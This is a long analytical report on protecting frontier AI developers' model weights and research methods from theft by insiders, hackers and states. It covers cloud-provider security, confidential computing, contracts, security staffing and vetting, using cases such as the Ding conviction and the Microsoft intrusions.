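In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). In September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller,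 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

It isn't obvious that Google's size was to blame. The volume of data it had to monitor wasn't in itself a disadvantage. Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, so a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 600 false alarms daily. A company a hundredth of the size would have only six, but Google can afford a hundred times as many investigators. It is harder for a large company's staff to know one another. At a 50-person startup, somebody would probably have noticed that a colleague who was supposedly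 at the office was on another continent.

Google kept records detailed enough to reconstruct uploads from the previous year. A startup without such records might never have learned what it had lost, and the public would never have heard of the case. It is therefore risky to conclude from known cases that large companies suffer more thefts.

The theft was also clumsy. The ruling that acquitted Ding of espionage called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone. He also advertised his Google experience on stage in Beijing, which a trained spy wouldn't have done. If an amateur could go undetected for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, no developer, large or small, should be confident of catching a professional.

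### Why know-how is harder to confine

Ding took know-how, which is harder to protect with compartments than weights are. In its 2026 follow-up on research methods, RAND lists 44 ways to steal them, six of which were not in its work on weights. The list includes reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal a secret in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The experts RAND consulted worried most about people as a source of leaks, and they thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick staff into giving up their passwords.

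Many employees need to understand a training method to use it, so the pool of insiders who know it tends to grow with the research staff. Turnover also enlarges the pool, because a company can cancel a former employee's access to the weights but can't make them forget how the model was trained. Suppose 200 people know a method that stays valuable for two years, and 15% of them leave and are replaced each year. After two years, 260 current and former employees know it. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them turns in a given year is 23%, compared with 18% for the 200 current staff alone.

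A hacker can steal details about a laboratory's technology without reaching its models. The New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (Metz, 2024) reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees at the time, so a company doesn't have to be large to leak this way.

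RAND proposes dividing up the know-how. It sets out five levels of protection for research methods, matched to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The second level relies on managers to share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The third introduces formal compartments with code names, access lists and monitoring of what passes between them. The fourth gives each compartment its own encryption keys, and the fifth puts the most sensitive compartments in separate buildings, with nobody working in more than one.

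RAND illustrates the levels with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how well a secret training recipe works with different data mixtures. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third level, the researcher gets a summary that answers the question without revealing the recipe. At the fifth, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a removable drive.

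Dividing a secret this way makes it much harder to steal the whole secret, though not to steal part of it. Suppose a company splits its methods among five compartments of 50 people each. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance that at least one compartment has a thief in a given year is 22%, the same as for an undivided group of 250. The chance that all five do is about one in 3.6 million. A state that deliberately recruited in every compartment would have far better odds, but it would have to run five operations instead of one.

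This protection hampers research because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND's top security level also includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly on-site living quarters. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it.

A startup with 30 researchers would probably severely disrupt its work by splitting them into five groups of six. It might do better to keep them together and accept that any one of them could reveal everything. If each person's annual chance of doing so (*p*) is 0.1%, the startup's risk is about 3% per year. A large laboratory is more likely to lose something but can limit what any one thief takes. To match the startup's 3% risk for its most valuable methods, it has to restrict them to about 30 people, so the rest of its research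 staff can't use them directly. The strongest argument that size makes security harder is therefore about research methods, and much of the burden of protecting them is slower research.

Stolen know-how is also worth less than stolen weights to many thieves. Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights, whereas a training method is useful only to someone who also has the data and engineers to apply it. But a well-equipped rival could use the method to improve every model it trained afterward, so a state with a strong AI industry of its own could gain more from the know-how than from the weights.

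### Software, sites and customers

Thiergart says complexity creates openings for attackers and thinks SL5 will require radically simpler systems. A large developer usually has more to simplify because it has more products, internal tools and code from outside suppliers. RAND warns, for instance, that a coding assistant with access to much of a company's code could reveal one team's secrets to another, which would defeat the purpose of separating them. A developer that rents its data centers is also exposed to any weaknesses in its cloud provider's security.

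A company can add a hundred products without endangering its model weights if none of them connects to where the weights are stored. But someone has to check for those connections, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems have 45 possible pairs, and 100 have 4,950. Keeping the weights on an isolated network avoids most of those checks, which is one reason a large developer gains more from isolation than a small one.

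Customers can also put the weights at risk if they receive copies. In January 2024, a model from the French startup Mistral appeared online without permission, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral was less than a year old and had a small staff, but giving customers copies meant that people it had never hired could leak its models. A much larger developer avoids that risk if it lets customers use its models only over the internet, though customers can still try to imitate a model by collecting its answers.

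### Are small developers safer, or just less interesting?

There is no useful breach rate for frontier developers, because there are too few of them and they don't report every incident. Data on ordinary companies suggests that large ones suffer more breaches, but not in proportion to their size.

The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, which randomly sampled about 2,200 businesses, found that 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 67% of medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 74% of large ones. The overall figure mainly describes very small firms, because most British businesses have fewer than ten employees. If 43% of ten-person firms were attacked and every employee added the same independent risk, a firm with 250 employees would almost certainly be attacked, but the figure for large firms is well below that. Large firms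 also have more people looking for attacks, so the real difference between large and small firms may be even smaller.

*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that successful attacks on American public companies were more common at larger and more visible firms. This finding is equally consistent with big firms being harder to defend and with attackers preferring them.

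Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, analyzed more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. Larger companies lost more money but a smaller share of their revenue, so an incident tends to hurt a small company more.

This evidence has limited relevance to theft by states. Most attacks in the British survey were phishing, meaning fraudulent messages designed to trick staff. Criminals send these to almost everyone, whereas an intelligence service picks its targets and tries not to be noticed. The cost of a typical data breach is also a poor guide to the damage from a stolen frontier model. That damage would be much the same whoever had trained the model.

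A small developer's apparent safety could easily come from a lack of interest. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of targeting a particular startup in a given year and an 80% chance of succeeding if it does. For a leading laboratory, suppose the figures are 60% and 30%. The startup's overall risk is 4% and the laboratory's is 18%, even though the startup is much easier to rob. If the startup then trains a model as good as the laboratory's, the state has the same reason to target both, and the startup's risk jumps to 48%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

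A small developer could keep some advantages after that point, because it has fewer people to vet, a simpler network and colleagues who know one another. If it used these advantages well, the state's chance of success might be well below 80%. But it would have to do so before its model attracted attention, and a low breach rate up to then would be poor evidence that it had done so.

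## AI laboratories and their cloud providers: who supplies the security

Most AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider and rely on its guards, technicians and software to protect their model weights. This could let a newcomer buy much of its security instead of building it. But the provider may also own part of the developer and compete with it.

### Who guards what

Cloud companies split security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility." The provider builds the data center, hires the guards, buys the servers and runs the network that connects them. It also runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers and keeps them apart. The AI developer, as the customer, decides who can log in and what each person can open. It also has to secure its own code, vet its staff and watch for insider theft.

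Careless customers can lose data even when their cloud provider's own systems are secure. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company. Those customers had not turned on multifactor login, and the security firm Mandiant found no sign that the criminals had broken into Snowflake itself. About 165 organizations received warnings that they might be affected.

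| Task | Google, on its own machines | Laboratory renting from a hyperscaler | Developer on a small cloud or its own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and guards | Google | Provider | Small cloud, landlord or developer |
| Hardware supply | Google, which designs its own AI chips | Provider | Whoever buys the chips |
| Hypervisor and network | Google | Provider | Small cloud or developer |
| Logins and permissions | Google | Laboratory, often through the provider's login system | Developer |
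| Code, weights and staff | Google | Laboratory | Developer |

Google is both the AI laboratory and the cloud provider, so it supplies all of this security itself. Its AI researchers can ask colleagues for a new chip security feature, and no outside cloud provider can access their models. Google's own employees are still a risk, as the Ding case showed.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent from hyperscalers, so they get buildings and guards of similar quality, but the provider's staff also become potential insider threats. If 50 laboratory employees and 50 of the provider's technicians could each help a thief, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year (*p* = 0.1%), the yearly risk that at least one does is 9.5%, compared with 4.9% for the laboratory's employees alone. The provider also takes on a larger share of the security work if it sells the laboratory's model through its own platform,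 because it then usually runs a working copy of the model.

A developer with its own site doesn't rely on a cloud provider, but it has to fill every role in the table itself. A developer that uses a small cloud provider hands over the same duties as a hyperscaler's customer does, but to a company with less money and experience.

### Turning a fixed cost into a fee

In the earlier example, SL5 cost $500 million a year plus 4% of computing, or 54% of a $1 billion computing budget and 6.5% of a $20 billion one. Suppose a provider could do $300 million of the fixed work once for all its customers, such as designing shielded halls and negotiating with chipmakers. If it spread that cost over $50 billion of computing sales, it would add 0.6% to every bill. Each developer would still pay $200 million for work it can't share. The small developer's total would fall to 24.6% of its computing budget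 and the large one's to 5.6%, so renting would remove more than half of the gap between them.

This assumes that the provider charges what the work costs. A developer would pay at most $300 million, the cost of doing the work itself. That is 30% of the small developer's computing budget but only 1.5% of the large one's, so a provider without competitors could charge the small developer a rate twenty times as high. Competition would lower the price, but few providers could offer anything close to SL5. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have a head start because they already run isolated clouds for US government secrets, although none of them built those clouds to train frontier models.

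### What the FTC found in the partnerships

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff published the findings a year later in a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then the three cloud companies had reportedly invested about $24 billion in the two laboratories, which had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

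These deals made computing cheaper for the partners. Some received much larger discounts than those advertised, though the FTC staff didn't know what other large customers had negotiated. Outsiders had more trouble getting chips. One provider wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. Newcomers can't benefit from renting if no provider will rent to them, and a provider with a stake in an established laboratory has a reason to serve other customers last.

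The FTC staff also found that several partnerships gave the provider access to the laboratory's core technology, including model specifications and development methods. At least one allowed the companies to place engineers in each other's teams. One company described these engineers as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The staff treated these arrangements as a competition issue because the providers also build AI models, but they are equally a security issue. A spy who wants a laboratory's methods can recruit someone at the provider instead of the laboratory, and the compartments that RAND recommends offer little protection if the contract gives the provider's engineers access to them.

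At least one laboratory also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it offered directly, so it couldn't release a new model itself before launching it there. A clause like this could prevent a laboratory from withholding its best model from a cloud it considered unsafe.

The report is limited as evidence because the staff anonymized much of what they found, had company information only up to September 2024 and did not assess whether the partnerships harmed competition. Two Republican commissioners dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025), and Ferguson became the agency's chairman days later. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) judged that the report's significance remained uncertain under the new administration.

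### The contracts in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both use more cloud providers than they once did. OpenAI, which used to run everything on Microsoft's cloud, has committed $250 billion to Microsoft and about $300 billion to Oracle, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). These figures are less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI has no public filing of its own.

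Anthropic had to describe its cloud contracts to investors when it went public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over the contracts' terms, that is about $34 billion a year.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. It can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. If Anthropic merely lost confidence in Microsoft's security, it would still have to pay about $6.7 billion a year, far more than the $1.3 billion that SL5 cost the large developer in the earlier example. Providers have less reason to compete on security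 when their biggest customers can't leave.

The suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of non-voting stock. Zinner writes that the agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each can waive its own cap. But Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that would help them compete.

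Owning part of an AI laboratory also gives a cloud provider a reason to protect it from theft, because the provider has much more to lose than if it only rented out the machines. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the companies' filings and found that Amazon values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion. If a theft reduced that value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum payments to it for a year.

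Anthropic also rents from much smaller companies, which depend on it far more than Alphabet and Microsoft do. Its contract with Akamai is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year, and its contract with Nscale about 23 times Nscale's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The equivalent figures are 4.1% for Alphabet and 2.1% for Microsoft. A small cloud provider therefore has a strong incentive to accept Anthropic's security terms, although it may struggle to carry them out. A startup that rents from the same provider would benefit if the provider applied the improvements to all its customers, but the startup couldn't have demanded them itself.

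Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which also develops AI models. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Zinner. That makes it easier for Anthropic to leave an insecure site, but it also lets its rival force it to move. If the site had been adapted for SL5, 90 days would be far too little time to prepare another.

Anthropic's plan for more independence, called Anthropic Direct, involves $125.2 billion in rent for dedicated data centers. Its partners will find the buildings and power and manage the sites (Forlini). Anthropic won't have to share these sites with a hyperscaler's other customers, but it will still depend on another company's staff. A newcomer would find this route hard to copy. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for Anthropic's chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show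 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic redacted the price of each group of chips, so outsiders can't work out how much of the rent pays for security.

### How two states got into Microsoft

All of this assumes that hyperscalers are good at security. Two intrusions at Microsoft give reason to doubt it.

In May 2023, hackers linked to China, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading the email of senior US officials. They had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign digital passes for consumer accounts. With it, they could forge a pass for almost any user, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forgeries work on company and government accounts too. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

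In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. The hackers had used a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft should have retired it years earlier, but it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after the manual process caused an outage. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

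The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a more expensive service that included detailed logs, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have those logs. Microsoft later made more of them available at no extra charge, but the case shows that a small developer can rent from the same provider as a large one and still get worse protection.

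The Midnight Blizzard intrusion began in November 2023, when hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords until they got into an old Microsoft test account. The account lacked multifactor login, a precaution that RAND puts at SL1. From there the hackers reached the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion in January 2024 and disclosed in March that the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code and internal systems.

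Neither group is known to have reached any model weights, and a company can protect its computing services better than its email. But neither group had to get past a security guard or tamper with a chip. A forged login credential for a laboratory's administrator could be just as useful to a thief, so a laboratory that relies on its provider's login system needs a second check that the provider can't override.

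Laboratories are not necessarily safer without hyperscalers. In September 2024, Microsoft reported that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, far more people than OpenAI and Anthropic then employed together. Smaller cloud providers might have similar weaknesses that nobody has investigated.

Security also differs among hyperscalers. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had redesigned its login system after a Chinese intrusion in 2009 so that, where possible, it checked each login token against a record of those it had issued, which wouldn't include a forged one. Laboratories rarely get evidence this good when choosing a provider, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

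### When several laboratories share a provider

Microsoft and Amazon both supply cloud computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, so one intrusion at either company could expose two of the leading laboratories. Whether this makes an attack more harmful depends on what the attacker wants.

If four laboratories with equally good models each use a different provider, and each provider has a 5% chance per year of letting a state in, the chance that at least one laboratory loses its weights in a given year is 18.5%. If all four use one excellent provider with a 3% chance, the figure is 3%. A state that wants a frontier model needs to steal only one, so sharing the best provider is much safer. Sharing would still be safer if the attacker's extra effort against such a valuable target raised the risk to 10%.

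Sabotage is different. With separate providers, the chance that all four laboratories suffer an intrusion in the same year is about one in 160,000, assuming that the intrusions are independent. With a shared provider it is 3%, or one in 33. A state that wanted to stop American AI development during a crisis, or plant backdoors in every leading model, would much prefer the shared provider. (All these probabilities are illustrative.)

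A laboratory that spreads its work over several clouds depends less on any one provider but gives thieves more places to try. If it keeps a full copy of its weights with six providers, each with a 3% yearly risk of theft, its total yearly risk is about 17%. It can limit the damage by keeping its best model with one or two providers and running weaker models elsewhere, unless a parity clause prevents this.

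### Renting without trusting the landlord

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running a program on someone else's machine without letting the owner see inside it. For a laboratory protecting its weights, it works roughly like this:

1. The chipmaker gives each processor its own secret key and publishes what others need to check that processor's signatures.
2. The laboratory starts its program in a protected area of the rented machine. The processor encrypts everything the program puts in memory, so the hypervisor and the provider's administrators see only scrambled data.
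3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it together with a random number that the laboratory has just sent. This signed statement is called an attestation. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old one.
4. The laboratory's key server, which it keeps outside the provider's control, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If they match, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected area can read.
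5. The program unlocks the weights inside the protected area. They stay encrypted on the way to the AI chips, which need similar protection of their own.

If this works, neither a hacker who takes over the hypervisor nor a curious employee of the provider gets anything useful. The laboratory still has to trust the chipmaker and its own program. An attestation shows which code is running, but that code could have a flaw that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to extract data, and that current products cannot prevent this. Encryption also cannot stop a provider from switching the machine off.

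Physical attack is the most serious limit on hardware protection, because the cloud provider has the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processors they tested always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could look for repeated patterns and recover the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With those keys, they could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. They could also defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips, because it relied on the host processor.

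A thief with such a key could run a fake machine anywhere and ask the laboratory's key server for the weights. The laboratory could accept only chips on its own list, but the thief might have taken apart one of those. It would have to keep the listed machines in locked cages and make sure nobody opened them, including the provider's technicians. Confidential computing reduces the number of people a laboratory has to trust, but for now the laboratory still needs reliable people to guard the machines.

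A version that withstood physical attack would greatly help competition. A small developer could rent from the cheapest cloud, even one owned by a rival, and providers could no longer charge extra for being trustworthy. The developer would still have to prepare and check its software for each type of chip, which is another fixed cost. Anthropic spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software that took years of investment, according to Forlini. A newcomer could save money by supporting only one type of chip, but it would depend on the companies that offer it.

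## Hiring security staff who can face state intelligence services

A developer that rents its machines still needs its own staff who know how intelligence services operate. Most corporate security teams spend their time on phishing, fraud and lost laptops, and few have ever done the work needed to defend against a state.

### Skills that governments teach

Counterintelligence officers work out how a foreign service would recruit an employee or plant a job candidate, and look for signs that it has begun. Insider-threat investigators pursue individual cases, which can involve reading access logs or interviewing a colleague about unexplained money. Hardware and emanations specialists check equipment for tampering and keep it from leaking secrets through radio signals or its power supply. Elite penetration testers attack the company with its permission, using methods that commercial scanning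 products don't cover.

Governments probably trained most of the people who can defend against state intelligence services, because much of the practice is legal only for governments. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), for example, may break into a foreign ministry's network as part of their job, which would be a crime for a private citizen. The US government also classifies parts of its standards for limiting the signals that electronic equipment leaks, and counterintelligence officers learn from case files that outsiders never see. The main exceptions are people who worked at companies that states attack constantly, such as Google and Microsoft, and this gives those companies another advantage.

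Job postings at AI developers are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. For its *Insider Risk Investigator* role, Anthropic seeks five to eight years in insider risk, corporate investigations or a related field, and lists government and counterintelligence experience as a plus. For *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* (2026), a penetration testing role, it prefers people from organizations that already defend against states. OpenAI requires at least ten years' experience for its *Hardware Platform Security Architect* and 15 for its *Data Center Security Technical Lead*, whose duties include stopping leaks through emanations and similar side channels. Because this experience takes years to acquire, a startup can't train such people in the time it takes to build a model.

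### Five levels of trust

Thiergart and colleagues sort a company's jobs into five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what each job gives access to. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86," modeled on the long questionnaire for US security clearances. The obligations increase with each level.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks |
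| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level, SenL-1, and every 13 months at the highest. Screening costs grow with headcount. For example, 1,000 people at SenL-1 need about 670 repeat screenings a year.

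Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and repair technicians from outside suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian.

### A minimum team for one site

These rules set a minimum team size for a site that runs day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them after vacation, sickness and training. Filling one post around the clock therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 4.9 people, or five in practice. The draft gives no staffing numbers, so the posts below are one plausible reading of it.

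| Job | Posts at any moment | People |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-5 custodians in the protected area | 2 | 10 |
| SenL-5 escort | 1 | 5 |
| Guards, one watching the alarms and one responding | 2 | 10 |
| Network monitoring | 1 | 5 |
| Specialists working days | – | 15 |
| Total | | 45 |

The 15 specialists might be four penetration testers, three insider-threat investigators, and two people each for counterintelligence, vetting, hardware and emanations, and infrastructure security. Network monitoring has to be continuous because intruders move quickly. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA who sits on OpenAI's board, said that attackers in 2018 took hours to spread from the first machine they entered (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). By 2025 the average was 29 minutes, so an analyst asleep at home could easily respond too late.

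On a looser reading, two people have to be present only when someone is working inside. If the company also limits such work to 50 hours a week, it needs three custodians and two escorts instead of ten and five, and the total falls to 35. However, a machine that fails at night may stay broken until morning. On either reading, the guard who responds to alarms also needs SenL-5 or an escort.

A team of ten custodians also weakens the two-person rule. If a foreign service recruited two of them and the company paired people at random, the two would be alone together about 25 times a year, because each works about 225 eight-hour shifts and has a one-in-nine chance of sharing any given shift with the other. With 50 custodians it would happen about five times a year, although a larger group is more likely to include a traitor.

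For a small developer, adding the security staff is a bigger problem than paying them. Suppose the specialists and network analysts cost $500,000 each per year including benefits, the custodians and escorts $300,000, and the guards $150,000. The team of 45 then costs $16 million, which is 1.6% of a $1 billion computing budget and 0.08% of a $20 billion one. The small developer's share is twenty times larger, but still too small to keep it out of the market. To add the team, however, a startup with 200 employees would have to grow by more than a fifth, while a company of 5,000 would grow by less than 1%.

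Large developers face this cost too, because most of the posts are tied to a particular site. Each additional site needs 25 more custodians, escorts and guards, even if the same specialists and network analysts cover every site. A company with ten sites would need 270 people, or 27 per site.

### What the work pays, and who is available

An ordinary corporate security job makes a useful comparison. OpenAI's *Risk Analyst, Corporate Security* (2026) offers much less than the specialist postings do.

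| Job | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|
| Data center security lead (OpenAI) | $324,000–$490,000 |
| Hardware security architect (OpenAI) | $293,000–$490,000 |
| Penetration tester (Anthropic) | $300,000–$320,000 |
| Insider-risk investigator (Anthropic) | $245,000–$305,000 |
| Corporate security risk analyst (OpenAI) | $142,500–$245,000 |

Part of the gap reflects seniority, and advertised ranges aren't the same as the pay people accept. OpenAI also offers equity. Rising pay for the same job would be a better sign of scarcity, and there may be one example. A second Anthropic posting for an insider-risk investigator offers $220,000 to $275,000. Neither posting is dated, but if the lower offer came first, the range rose by about 11%. Even then, one job at one fast-growing company would be weak evidence.

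A small developer could match these salaries. Paying 15 specialists an extra $100,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or 0.15% of a $1 billion computing budget. The developer would have more trouble matching the equity, since shares in a startup may turn out to be worthless.

Surveys of the whole profession provide little information about this group. ISC2, an association that certifies security workers, surveyed nearly 16,000 of them for its *Cybersecurity Workforce Study* (2024) and estimated a worldwide shortage of 4.8 million people. It calculated the shortage by subtracting the number of security staff already working from the number it estimated organizations would need to be properly protected. The figure therefore measures need rather than vacancies, and ISC2 earns money from training people to fill the gap. Respondents blamed tight budgets more often than a lack of talent. The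 shortage includes staff needed by employers such as hospitals that can't afford a security analyst and aren't competing with OpenAI for emanations engineers.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable count of people who can defend against states. The SL5 project has brought together more than 100 security specialists from AI developers, US intelligence and elsewhere, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on an AI safety training program's website. That shows such people exist in useful numbers, but not how many would change jobs. Suppose 2,000 Americans are qualified and 10% of them, or 200, change jobs each year. If five leading developers each hire 30, 50 remain for all other employers, and a newcomer that needs 15 has to hire 30% of them.

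Cuts at US agencies since 2025 have put more security workers on the market, but not necessarily ones with the skills AI developers need. By June 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Many of them probably have general defensive skills, which are more useful to a hospital than to an AI developer looking for counterintelligence specialists.

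The FBI's counterintelligence squads are closer to what AI developers need. They have fallen to as little as half strength in many field offices, according to Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026). But *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) attributes the cuts to the bureau's new focus on violent crime and immigration, so some of the missing agents may still work there on other duties. A depleted squad also gives less help to a developer that suspects a spy, which would most affect startups without their own investigators.

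Other agencies are short of staff too. According to a congressional audit, the National Nuclear Security Administration has lost more staff than it recently gained and has cut back its oversight of nuclear material security (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). The NSA is reportedly asking former staff to return (Francis, 2026, *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*).

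These departures help companies that are hiring now. Later entrants, such as a developer that needs its first counterintelligence officer in 2032, may find fewer candidates, because agencies that lose experienced staff also have fewer people to train replacements. Nakasone said half of the government's national security workforce is over 50, only 10% is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately.

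### What a private employer can't check

Even with good investigators, a company can't vet candidates as thoroughly as a government can. A government agency can search intelligence files, and a candidate who knowingly lies on the SF-86, the US questionnaire for national security positions, commits a federal crime. A company has to rely on public and commercial records, references and the candidate's own account, and a candidate who lies to it usually risks only losing the job. US law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants.

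State and local laws further restrict background checks by private employers. OpenAI's job posting *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* says the company will consider qualified applicants with arrest or conviction records, in line with fair-chance laws in California and some of its cities. There are good reasons for these laws, but they apply even when OpenAI is hiring people to detect spies among its staff.

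A company that rejected all foreigners would lose many of its best researchers, and a foreign intelligence service could still recruit citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends assessing each person's risk, as employers may do under some US arms-export rules. Those rules don't disqualify people for their nationality alone, and employers may instead look for close contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel there. This is fairer than screening by nationality and probably more accurate, but it takes more work.

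Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough for SL5. A later version of their rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets companies choose between the SenL system and a formal partnership with the government. The partnership would give the strongest assurance, but it may need new legal authority. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) also lists wider access to government vetting as an option.

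Government vetting also causes delays. In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If a government agency has to wait for its own recruits, a startup could wait a long time. A company also generally needs a government contract or sponsor before its staff can get clearances, which again favors incumbents that already work for the Defense Department.

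### Sharing specialists and using AI

A small developer doesn't have to employ every specialist full time. If it needs four penetration testers for nine weeks a year, a specialist firm could send the same four testers to five developers in turn, and each developer would pay for less than one full-time tester. Outside firms can share staff for emanations surveys and background interviews in the same way. If outside firms replaced nine of the 15 specialists, the developer would need 36 people of its own, most of them custodians, escorts and guards who have to be at the site.

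Sharing testers also creates a security risk. A tester who works for five developers knows the weak points of all five, and a foreign intelligence service that recruited that tester would learn them all. The largest customers may also book the best teams first.

AI could reduce the need for scarce experts more directly. In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. By November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Finding that many by hand would have taken a large team of experts, but somebody still has to fix them. A startup with little software of its own would have fewer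 flaws to fix, though it would still have to wait for its suppliers to fix theirs.

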